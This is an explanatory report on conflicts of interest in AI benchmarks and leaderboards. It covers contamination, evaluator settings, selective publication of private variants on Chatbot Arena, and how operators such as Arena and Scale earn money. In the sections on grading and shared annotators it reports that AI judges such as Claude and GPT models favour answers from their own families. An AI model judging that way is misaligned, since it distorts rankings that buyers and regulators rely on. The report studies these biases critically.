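# Who audits AI leaderboards and forecasting tournaments

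## How an AI score is produced and who controls each step

People compare AI models mainly by their scores on standardised tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA, one of the most widely cited, has 448 multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by score. The French government's chatbot-comparison service, for example, published one in November 2025 and, according to *compar:IA* (2026), updates it every week from users' votes between pairs of answers. In a *forecasting tournament*, people or AI systems give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The Metaculus Cup, for example, is open to both. The *operator* is the body that runs the benchmark, leaderboard or tournament and publishes the scores. The *entrants* are the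 companies, teams or models it scores.

A *holdout set* is a set of test questions or answers that the operator keeps from every entrant in order to check scores on unseen material. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how organisers of machine-learning competitions rank participants on one secret set while the contest runs and pick the winner on another that nobody has used before. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training or tuning data. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) retell a case from 2023 in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces that dated from before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones.

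Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, says benchmarks both measure AI models and steer the field. In 1987, the best AI did no better than plain statistical methods on a speech-recognition test from DARPA, a US defence research agency, and funding dried up. In 2012, the image-classification test ImageNet set off the deep-learning boom.

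Hardt describes the basic procedure in an essay, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers split their data in two, train models on one part however they like, and rank the models on the other. Under statistical theory, the test part should stay private, because anyone who tries many models on it and keeps the best is selecting partly for luck on those particular questions. Researchers put it on the internet anyway. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because, according to Hardt, this did surprisingly little harm. A model's score on one image collection did not carry over to the next, but the order of the models largely did.

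Language models have weakened this reassurance. They train on huge amounts of text scraped from the web, so an outsider cannot know how much of a test a model has already seen. A worse model that scores higher "may have simply crammed better for the test", as Hardt puts it. The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret, but then outsiders cannot rerun the test to check the result, as anyone with access to the model can do with a public test. They have to trust whoever has *custody*, meaning control over the questions, the answers, the scoring runs and the decision to publish.

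### Six steps from question to score

Suppose a company has trained a new model, and an operator wants to score it on a science test about as long as GPQA. (GPQA itself no longer separates the best models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* declared it saturated in May 2026.) Someone has to write the questions, hold them, run the model on them, grade the answers, publish the score and correct any mistakes. One organization may do all of this, or several may divide the work.

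The question-writer chooses the subjects, sets the difficulty and discards drafts. Readers see only the questions that survive, so they couldn't tell if the writer had discarded drafts that a favoured model got wrong. Bias can also be unintentional. Operators increasingly use AI models to generate test questions, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that this alone can change the ranking of the models tested. AI models also supplied most of the questions in *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand software version rules, but no model did significantly better on questions from its own maker's models. However, the largest gap, ten points for GPT-4.1, was based on only 60 such questions and would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. Two independent programs also determined the correct answers, which gave the question-writers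 much less room to favour a model than they would have in an open-ended task.

The next step is storing the questions. Whoever stores them can show them to an entrant or train their own model on them, and outsiders would see only a better score. Detecting this requires fresh questions of the same kind, which is how the Codeforces case was discovered. Developers seldom report the overlap between training and test data. In one study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, only nine of 30 models came with such a report. An operator can at least show that its questions have not changed. *IBIB* (2026), a private benchmark of business AI systems, uses a cryptographic fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the files. The fingerprint cannot show that the original questions were fair, and the paper acknowledges that a private test is "unfalsifiable by the reader".

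The tester who runs the model chooses the wording of the prompt, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the answers), the number of attempts and, for longer tasks, the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, by a research group that runs its own evaluations, finds choices like these at every stage. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports the group's figures. The same model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, depending on configuration, and changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The computer's memory limit can also affect the result. Anthropic, testing its own set-up for a benchmark of command-line tasks, noticed that a strict limit can end a run because of a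 brief spike in memory use, when the model would otherwise have succeeded. A tester could try several reasonable configurations and keep the one with the highest score without breaking any written rule, and nobody else could tell unless the settings were public.

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but open answers need a judge, which is now often another AI model. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that Claude and GPT models tend, as judges, to give higher marks to answers from their own families. These effects are often small, but so are the gaps between leading models, and the paper warns that the effects can change rankings. Whoever chooses the judge can therefore influence the result.

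In forecasting, the equivalent of grading is *resolution*, the decision on how a question came out. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, so a single debatable ruling can determine which score they get. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives an example from prediction markets, where people bet on events. One question about Iran's supreme leader losing power included the case where he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which leaves unclear whether half an hour in a stuck lift would count. At Kalshi, one of these markets, a staff member decides. Outsiders can see and dispute the ruling, but they would have trouble showing that the staff member would have ruled differently if the other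 side had stood to gain.

Published scores reflect luck as well as choice. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) considers GPQA's 448 questions weak support for claims about "graduate-level reasoning". Suppose ten equally good models can each answer 80% of all possible questions of this kind. On a sample of 448, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 448), or about 1.9 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, the top score will on average be about 2.9 points above the model's true level. The real figure is smaller because models that face the same questions share some of their luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and shows that the distortion shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

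A company can also produce that gain on purpose through *selective reporting*, for example by testing ten versions of its model and publishing only the best score, which looks ordinary to readers. This is easiest with *pre-release testing*, in which an operator scores a model privately or under a code name before its announcement. Pre-release testing has caused the most argument at Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes.

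When mistakes surface after publication, somebody has to decide whether to repair the test, re-score the old entrants and announce the change. An operator could bias the results by correcting only the errors that lowered a favoured entrant's score, even if each correction were right. The operator could also do nothing. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that over 60% of the test's 2025 mentions in model announcements came after the report.

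### What depends on the scores

Scores are most visible in marketing. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks that 11 model builders highlighted across 139 releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one builder's releases, so customers could rarely compare two companies' claims directly. Builders also choose how to label what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it as one, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

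Buyers have little besides benchmark rankings to help them choose a model. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) drew on interviews with eight computer-science researchers, seven of whom knew that companies game benchmarks. People outside language research use the same rankings to choose models for practical work, and the paper warns that they may lack the expertise to question them.

The link is looser for investors. Hardt observes that chief executives now recite benchmark scores to shareholders. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive over three days around 29 releases from leading developers, and that the gap was nearly four times as large as around 36 releases from other companies. But a release brings much more news than just a score. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*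 (2026) reports that after the Chinese model came out on 20 January 2025, prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Market commentators attributed part of the fall in prices to claims that the model was cheap to train. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of a benchmark result from the effect of other news.

People bet on AI leaderboard rankings in a small prediction market. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives the terms of a bet that pays out on whichever company holds first place on Chatbot Arena, with alphabetical order as the last tiebreaker. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* puts trading on November 2026's best model at about $1.95 million. Anyone who knows a ranking before it is published could make money by betting on it.

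Governments have also written benchmarks into law. Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models are classified as posing systemic risk, and they are relevant to the accuracy and security requirements for high-risk systems. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, conclude that benchmarks are not fit to serve these purposes alone. Gasser, Mayer-Schonberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, object that oversight based on benchmarks misses how models "perform for the test".

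### Four kinds of conflict

An operator or evaluator has a *conflict of interest* when it stands to gain from a particular result, whether or not it acts on that. In AI testing, these conflicts take four main forms, which often overlap.

The operator may also build entrants. *IBIB* was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells business AI systems, and it ranks eleven systems from other companies, several of them competitors. Model builders do something similar when they write a test and report their own model's score on it, as they did with 36 of the benchmarks Baack and colleagues counted. Such an operator can act at any of the six steps, and only this kind of operator can train its own product on the questions.

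If the companies on a leaderboard also buy data, private evaluations or advice from its operator, a harsh result may lose the operator a customer. This pressure mostly affects publication and correction, where delay or silence is easy to explain.

Sometimes an entrant funds or owns the test. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI produced with funding from OpenAI. The main concern in such cases is what the funder may see, and whether its rivals may see it too.

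The last form involves no payment. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation that tests a developer's models but is separate from the developer. It often needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer can refuse next time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the organisations behind the leading tests have some tie of employment, funding or access to the systems they evaluate. If that is right, it is more useful to ask which steps a given tie can affect than whether a tie exists.

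None of this amounts to misconduct, which requires somebody to change, leak or hide something for the sake of a result. Iterate.ai's staff declared their interest and left their own company's results out of the paper. Most of the flaws that Eriksson and colleagues review, from poor documentation to tests that don't measure what their names suggest, can also arise without bad faith. In one case, a model appeared to diagnose collapsed lungs from X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. Unlike an honest error of this kind, a biased choice serves a particular party's interests, although any single instance may look exactly like an error.

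In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings, and added that people who administer benchmarks often do not report the prompt or temperature they used. Nobody could tell from this evidence whether Anthropic had chosen its settings to raise the score or for some ordinary reason.

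Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for their own models from 2023 to 2025 with scores from its own runs. Most agreed closely, and Epoch AI judged systematic overstatement to be rare. Even allowing for Epoch AI's tie to OpenAI, this is evidence against assuming that companies inflate their scores when they grade themselves. But the comparison covers only one public test, on which inflated claims are easy to expose. It also would not reveal contamination, which raises both the developer's score and Epoch AI's.

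## How leaderboard operators earn their money

The main AI leaderboards are free to read but expensive to run. Their operators earn most of their income from businesses that build or use AI, including companies whose models they rank. The operators sell private tests, analysis and data, often to customers who care a great deal about where they rank. No evidence has emerged that any of the four operators described here sells places in its ranking.

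### Arena and Design Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and relied on grants and donations. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists Google's data-science platform Kaggle among the donors, so Google, whose models are ranked on Chatbot Arena, was helping to fund the ranking before Arena had a product to sell.

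The researchers turned the project into a company in April 2025. LMArena said at the time that it had not fully worked out a business model, but that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". It began selling these that September. Its launch announcement, *AI Evaluations*, offers buyers samples of user feedback, agreed delivery times and detailed reports on how LMArena's unpaid voters judged their models. The investment-research firm Sacra reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that the price depends on how many comparisons, votes and prompts the customer uses. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use the evaluations to refine their models.

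The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, and Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledges that this income does not recur as subscription income would. Large customers probably have more leverage as a result, since they can spend less without cancelling anything.

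Arena's investors include venture capital firms and the University of California's investment arm. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October 2026 round, which valued the company at $3.1 billion. Both firms have also invested in labs that Arena ranks. Khosla was an early backer of OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Their interests in the ranking partly cancel out because these labs are rivals, but this doesn't protect labs that neither firm has backed.

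Arena separates its paid work from its public ranking mainly by promising to evaluate all publicly released models by the "same fair methodology regardless of any commercial interest". The launch announcement does not mention separate staff for the two activities or an outside auditor. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* points out that the paid tests run on the same voting system as the public ones. This makes it harder to give customers special rules, but a change made to please a customer could also affect the public ranking. Customers can also test unreleased models on Arena, under rules that have caused a long dispute.

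Arena is also entering a business in which its votes could directly affect how much money entrants make. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* reports that the votes help train Max, a product that chooses which AI model handles a user's request. A model that users like would gain traffic from Arena as well as publicity.

Design Arena, which asks users to vote between designs made by AI models, depends even more heavily on the companies whose models it ranks. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, most of its revenue comes from a small number of large customers. AI labs pay it for private evaluations, data on users' preferences, benchmarking on launch day and diagnosis of weaknesses. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Стартап Design Arena привлёк $7,9 млн на платформу*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts its revenue at $60 million a year. The company has about ten employees and announced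 a first funding round of $7.9 million in August 2026. At $60 million a year, customers pay more in two months than the investors put in, and losing a single lab could hurt the company badly.

Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* lists Design Arena's safeguards: it pairs models at random, hides their names, publishes their settings and marks results with few votes as preliminary. These measures make it hard for voters to favour a particular company. They do less to restrain Design Arena itself, which collects and counts the votes. Its terms also let it share users' content with model developers, who may then be able to train on the kind of request used to rank their models.

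### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis mostly runs tests itself and combines the results into an overall score called the Intelligence Index. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, described the business in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). The company had just over 20 employees and two main groups of customers. Large companies subscribe to reports that help them choose AI products, and companies that build AI pay for private benchmarking. Hill-Smith said "no one pays to be on the website". The founders gave no revenue figure.

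Artificial Analysis lists eight individual backers, including the interviewer, Shawn Wang, but does not give the size of their stakes. Some of the others have ties to entrants. Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross went to work for Meta in 2025.

A lab that gives Artificial Analysis private access to a model could secretly supply a better version than the public gets. The company therefore repeats the tests through accounts that the lab can't trace to it, a practice it calls its mystery shopper policy. Hill-Smith said that no lab had ever objected. But the policy can't protect entrants against favouritism by Artificial Analysis.

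Some model developers also help design Artificial Analysis's tests. In September 2026, the company launched an index of how well models find and fix security flaws in software (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Nvidia and IBM, which both build AI models, advised on its scope and method. Two other companies, Vercel and Collinear AI, each contributed a test that remains private. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, also backs Artificial Analysis. A separate Artificial Analysis index includes Nvidia's test of whether models use software tools at the right times. Artificial Analysis names all these contributors, and outside expertise may well improve the tests. But a contributor knows its own questions in advance, and readers can't check how it has used them.

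### Data vendors that also rank models

Scale AI makes its money by selling training data that people have written or checked. Sacra puts its annualised revenue at $1.5 billion. Scale also runs leaderboards that rank models from Meta and its rivals. In June 2025 Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale at a valuation of $29 billion and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

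Scale's SEAL leaderboards use private questions and experts who write or judge answers. In September 2025, Scale added a public ranking called SEAL Showdown. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), its voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid, but get free access to models that would cost hundreds of dollars a month. Private questions make it harder for entrants to cheat, and unpaid voters have less reason to please Scale's customers. Neither measure shows whether Scale keeps its data sales separate from its rankings. Two other data vendors, Surge AI and Mercor, also publish benchmarks, which Sacra says help them sell their other services.

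| Operator | What AI developers buy | Annualised revenue | Owners and backers | Main stated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Reports based on user votes | $100 million (June 2026) | Founders, venture firms, University of California | Same method for all released models |
| Artificial Analysis | Private benchmarking | Undisclosed | Founders and individual backers | No payment for listing; undercover retests |
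| Design Arena | Private tests and preference data | $60 million (August 2026) | Founders and venture investors | Random pairing, hidden names, public settings |
| Scale AI | Training data | $1.5 billion for the whole company | Meta and other investors | Private questions; unpaid voters for Showdown |

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that it is risky for one company to both sell training data and rank models. It reproduces a screenshot in which Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers, at a time when Scale was also ranking their models. Such a vendor has a commercial reason to write tests that suit its customers' strengths. Bias could also arise by accident. The vendor's test questions may resemble the training data it sells, which would give its customers' models an advantage. If the same annotators write the training answers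 and later judge the test, they may also prefer models that have learned to answer as they do.

According to the post, Google trained its Gemma family of open models on conversations from Chatbot Arena to raise their rating there, which shows how useful such inside material can be. Arena was the evaluator in that case and did not sell training data, but the distinction has since become less clear. LMArena says it shares a percentage of the data it collects with model developers, and Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale, Surge and Mercor.

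To estimate the effect of shared annotators, the researchers simulated two vendors, using GPT-4o as the annotator for one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other. Each annotator answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both annotators then judged the two trained models on 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude did so 60.9% of the time.

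The post converts these results into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. GPT-4o's student model scored 1003 when the judge was GPT-4o and 959 when it was Claude. That 44-point difference is large, given that companies boast on social media about leads of 5 to 20 points.

The two judges disagreed far more than chance would explain, but the experiment can't show which of them was biased. The post's "self-bias" figures, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, both come from the same disagreement. GPT-4o chose its own pupil in 93 more cases than Claude did, so Claude necessarily chose the other pupil in 93 more cases than GPT-4o did. The percentages differ only because the post divides 93 by different totals, so the gap between them doesn't support its suggestion that the two judges may differ in how they evaluate. Claude's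 pupil may have been better, in which case GPT-4o was the biased judge. Or the two pupils may have been equally good, and only Claude favoured its own. A third judge with no connection to either model would have helped to settle this.

The simulation also differs from the real market. It used AI models in place of human annotators, and each trained model learned from only one vendor, whereas a large lab can buy from several and train on other data too. On the other hand, it assumed that both vendors acted in good faith, and it left out the effect of similar questions. Scale's conflict of interest is well documented and the mechanism is plausible, but the post does not show that human annotators behave this way or that any Scale ranking has favoured a customer.

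### The operators' defence

The operators reply that neutrality is what they sell. When it raised its first $100 million, LMArena wrote that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust". TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) reports a January 2026 interview in which the company said that even a nine-figure payment for first place would not be worth taking, because it would destroy the company's value. In its October 2026 funding announcement, which IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes in Chinese, Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use.

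They also argue that entrants want accurate scores. A lab that pays for a private evaluation usually wants to know what to fix, so an inflated score would waste its money. This is convincing for private reports, but in a public ranking a lab has good reason to want a generous score for itself and accurate ones for its rivals. Hill-Smith answers that each lab wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results, so the labs collectively support strict rules even if each would welcome an exception for itself.

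The founders of Artificial Analysis paid for its first round of tests themselves, and it cost only hundreds of dollars. Costs have since risen steeply, partly because there are many more models and the tasks are longer and more complex. The company also adds to its costs by repeating tests until it is 95% confident that the Intelligence Index is accurate to within about one point. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, agrees that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. An operator that refused all money from AI companies would need other funding, and Arena did not manage to replace that money even as a university project.

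### Whether outsiders could detect a small bias

Concern for reputation deters favouritism only if it has a reasonable chance of being exposed, though even a small chance may be enough to deter a deliberate sale. Suppose exposure would wipe out Arena's entire $3.1 billion value. A 1% risk of exposure would then cost its owners $31 million on average, nearly a third of what all its customers together were paying per year in June 2026. That seems too great a risk to take for one customer, especially since several people would probably have to know about the deal and any of them could talk.

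Smaller favours are much harder to detect. Suppose two models are equally good and the operator tilts its ranking so that one leads by 5 Elo points, enough for its developer to advertise. A true lead of that size would mean winning about 50.7% of votes. An outsider who ran a separate vote would need about 18,500 votes between the two models for even a 50% chance of ruling out a real 5-point lead at the usual 95% confidence level. For a 44-point lead, about 240 votes would be enough. Even a larger vote could not show that the operator had tilted the ranking, because different voters have different tastes. Scale says that other platforms draw mostly technology enthusiasts, while its own voters are more varied. If so, Arena's and Scale's results could differ by far more than 5 points even if both operators were honest.

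Outsiders can also recalculate the ranking from votes that Arena releases. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) reports 50 million votes since the company's first funding round and 145,000 comparisons released as open data, or about 0.3% as many. If 100 models shared those comparisons equally, each would appear in 2,900 of them, and its rating would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, too wide to reveal a 5-point bias. Arena also chooses what to release, so an outsider would not know if it had already removed some votes. Paying customers are better placed to check their own results because, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), they receive samples of the feedback behind them.

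Artificial Analysis's index is easier to check where it relies on public tests. Other tests are largely private. For example, Artificial Analysis has published only 10% of the questions in its test of factual knowledge. It also decides which tests count towards the index and how much weight each gets. Readers can see these decisions but can't tell whether a customer's interests influenced them.

Any operator can favour a large customer in everyday decisions, such as whose complaint to look into first or which test category to add next, with little risk to its reputation. Credit-rating agencies, which also take money from the companies they rate, have long defended themselves by arguing that the need to protect their reputation keeps them honest.

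Competitors hurt by a bias are the most likely to notice it. If a ranking seemed to favour Google, OpenAI could afford to investigate. But if a ranking slightly favoured all paying customers over everyone else, the losers would mostly be universities and small open-model teams, which can least afford to investigate. Arena offers these groups flexible pricing, which makes it easier for them to become customers but does not help them detect a bias.

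Reputation also matters less if customers have no alternative. Sacra argues that buyers of AI evaluations can switch quickly if they suspect bias. Design Arena and SEAL Showdown, like Arena, rank models by users' votes, though The Next Web overlooks them when it says that Arena has had no direct competitor since a start-up called Yupp closed in March 2026. Still, the leading labs routinely cite Arena in their launch announcements, and a lab that left in protest would give up that publicity.

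A discredited leaderboard would threaten Arena's whole business, but a data vendor such as Scale could close its rankings and go on selling data. The risk of losing a good reputation therefore protects readers least when the company that ranks the models also sells data to train them. The best available check would be whether Scale's customers rank higher on its leaderboards than elsewhere, and whether a model's rank rises after its maker starts buying from Scale. Outsiders would need to know who paid, how much and when. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes that evaluators declare such ties in a "Financial Incentive Statement", but a list of customers without amounts or dates would not be enough for this test.

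## Private testing and selective publication on Chatbot Arena

Pre-release testing on Chatbot Arena lets a developer withdraw a model that scores poorly in private tests, or enter several variants at once and release the one that scores best. Arena says this helps everyone find better models. Its critics say a few large companies can publish the best of many tries while their competitors publish their only one. How much a company gains depends on how Arena turns votes into ratings and how much the variants differ.

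### How votes become ratings

Users can pick the better of two anonymous answers to their request or call a tie. Arena feeds the votes into the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every entrant a single rating. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the gap between their ratings. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes that don't end in a tie (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25))).

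Arena calculates ratings from votes. *VisionArena* (2024), which describes a version of the leaderboard for models that can read images, explains that a logistic regression is used to find the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Two models can get comparable ratings even if they have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds are 3 to 2 each time. Multiplying them gives 9 to 4, so A should beat C in 69% of votes.

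The rating formula is slightly off for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests, but the formula predicted only 60.3% from their results against other models. Between versions of a single model, the votes matched a rating gap 37% larger than the actual one. A company choosing between its own variants may therefore underestimate how clearly users prefer one of them. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the formula works well enough for ranking.

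Private testing causes a different problem because the formula treats each published rating as an ordinary measurement, even though the company may have picked it from a dozen or more ratings.

### The gain from testing many variants

If a company tests N variants whose measured ratings are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best rating falls below a given level only if all N ratings do. If each variant has a probability F of falling below that level, ten variants all do so with probability F^10. This equals 50% when F is 0.933, so the median best rating is 1.5s above the average. For 27 variants, F is 0.975 and the median is about 1.95s above the average. The mean best rating is slightly higher, at 1.54s above the average for ten variants and 2.00s for 27.

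If s is 10 rating points, the best of ten variants will score about 15 points above the average variant, and the best of 27 about 20 points above it. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of votes, but companies have advertised smaller leads. A 20-point gain could also reverse a ranking. If a company's variants are on average 15 points worse than a rival's only entry, the best of 27 will still tend to score 5 points higher than that entry.

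Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Three variants give about 8 points, and going from 27 to 54 adds less than 3.

The variants' ratings scatter partly because of noise, since even identical copies of a model face different users and requests. After n votes, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The ratings also scatter because the variants really differ, as developers change the training data and tuning between them. The variances from noise and real differences add up to s². With 3,000 votes per variant and s at 10, noise contributes 40 of the 100 units of variance and real differences contribute 60. On average, the winner's lead divides in the same proportion, so of the 20 points that the best of 27 variants gains, about 8 are luck and 12 reflect a real preference among Arena's voters.

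### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In April 2025 researchers led by the AI company Cohere published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of these practices that later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Arena ranks Cohere's models, so the company stood to gain if customers took a leaderboard dominated by its rivals less seriously. Particle's *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns* lists Stanford, MIT and the research institute Ai2 as the other participants, and Arena ranks Ai2's models too. But Cohere had records that most outsiders lacked, because Arena shares some data with the developers it ranks.

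The researchers collected about two million battles, as Arena calls its contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They combined Arena's public data with 43,729 battles that Arena had shared with Cohere, old copies of the leaderboard and the requests that Arena users had sent to Cohere's models. Private tests were missing from the battle records, apparently because Arena removes them before releasing data. To find them, the researchers ran a script that opened 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena throws out votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

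On the main leaderboard, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Cohere had four, which it entered as experiments for the study. On a separate leaderboard for models that read images, they found 16 more from Meta. They found none from academic labs.

The count relies on what the models called themselves. The researchers attributed seven of the 27 models to Meta, code-named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, based on between one and four replies each in which the model said it was Llama. That is weak evidence because other companies also build on Llama. Two of Nvidia's private models, for example, called themselves Llama Nemotron. But the true number for Meta could also be higher, because the researchers found 14 private models that they could not trace to anyone. Arena did not dispute the figure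 of 27 in its reply. According to Particle, Google DeepMind disputed some of the study's other numbers.

The researchers never saw the private variants' scores, so they could not tell whether Meta had released its highest-scoring variant or how far apart the 27 scores were. Without that information, nobody outside Meta and Arena can calculate how much Meta gained.

To gauge the size of the effect, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its own Aya-Vision-8B in March 2025 without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. A company that always published the higher of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average from luck alone.

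Cohere also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point difference has a margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant, though the true difference may be much smaller. One pair of models can't show how much a large company's variants typically differ.

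### Unequal data, exposure and removal

Private testing also gives companies data. Each battle sends the user's request to both models, and a company that runs its own model can keep every request it receives. Other companies often run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so the developers of those models may have to ask Arena for a sample, which Arena limited to 20% of the votes involving their models. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received an estimated 62.8%, 68 times as much as Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley combined. These estimates don't show whether the companies trained on the data.

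Some models also appeared in far more battles than others. On 31 January 2025, a private Google model called enigma was in 52 of the 152 battles that the script opened. On 28 February, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 was in 34 of 100. The highest share for any model from the start-up Reka was 5 of 151. The study compares each company's highest share for any model on any day, which is itself a best-of-N figure and so exaggerates the share of companies with many models. Even so, chance could not produce the tenfold difference between Google and Reka.

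Arena also retires models, often without announcing it. Between early March and late April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena's public list named only 47 as retired. The researchers classed 80% of proprietary models as retired or inactive, compared with about 88% of open ones. A retired model's rating reflects the requests users made while it was active, and those requests change over time. Russian accounted for 1% of requests in April 2023 and 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian would have gained from staying active. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model before the mix of tasks shifted was enough to change the order of the ranking.

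### What the gain of 112% measures

In one experiment, the researchers tested whether training on Arena data helps a model please Arena's voters. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 requests from a test called Arena-Hard.

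| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Gain relative to no Arena data | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 82% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112% | 65.9% |

The gain of "up to 112%" is relative to the first version's win rate of 23.5%. In absolute terms, the win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points. The same rise from 40% would have been a gain of 66%. The best version matched Llama 3.1 8B, which was far from the top of the leaderboard. None of the versions improved on general knowledge, which suggests that the Arena data mainly taught the model to give the kind of answer the judge preferred on this kind of request.

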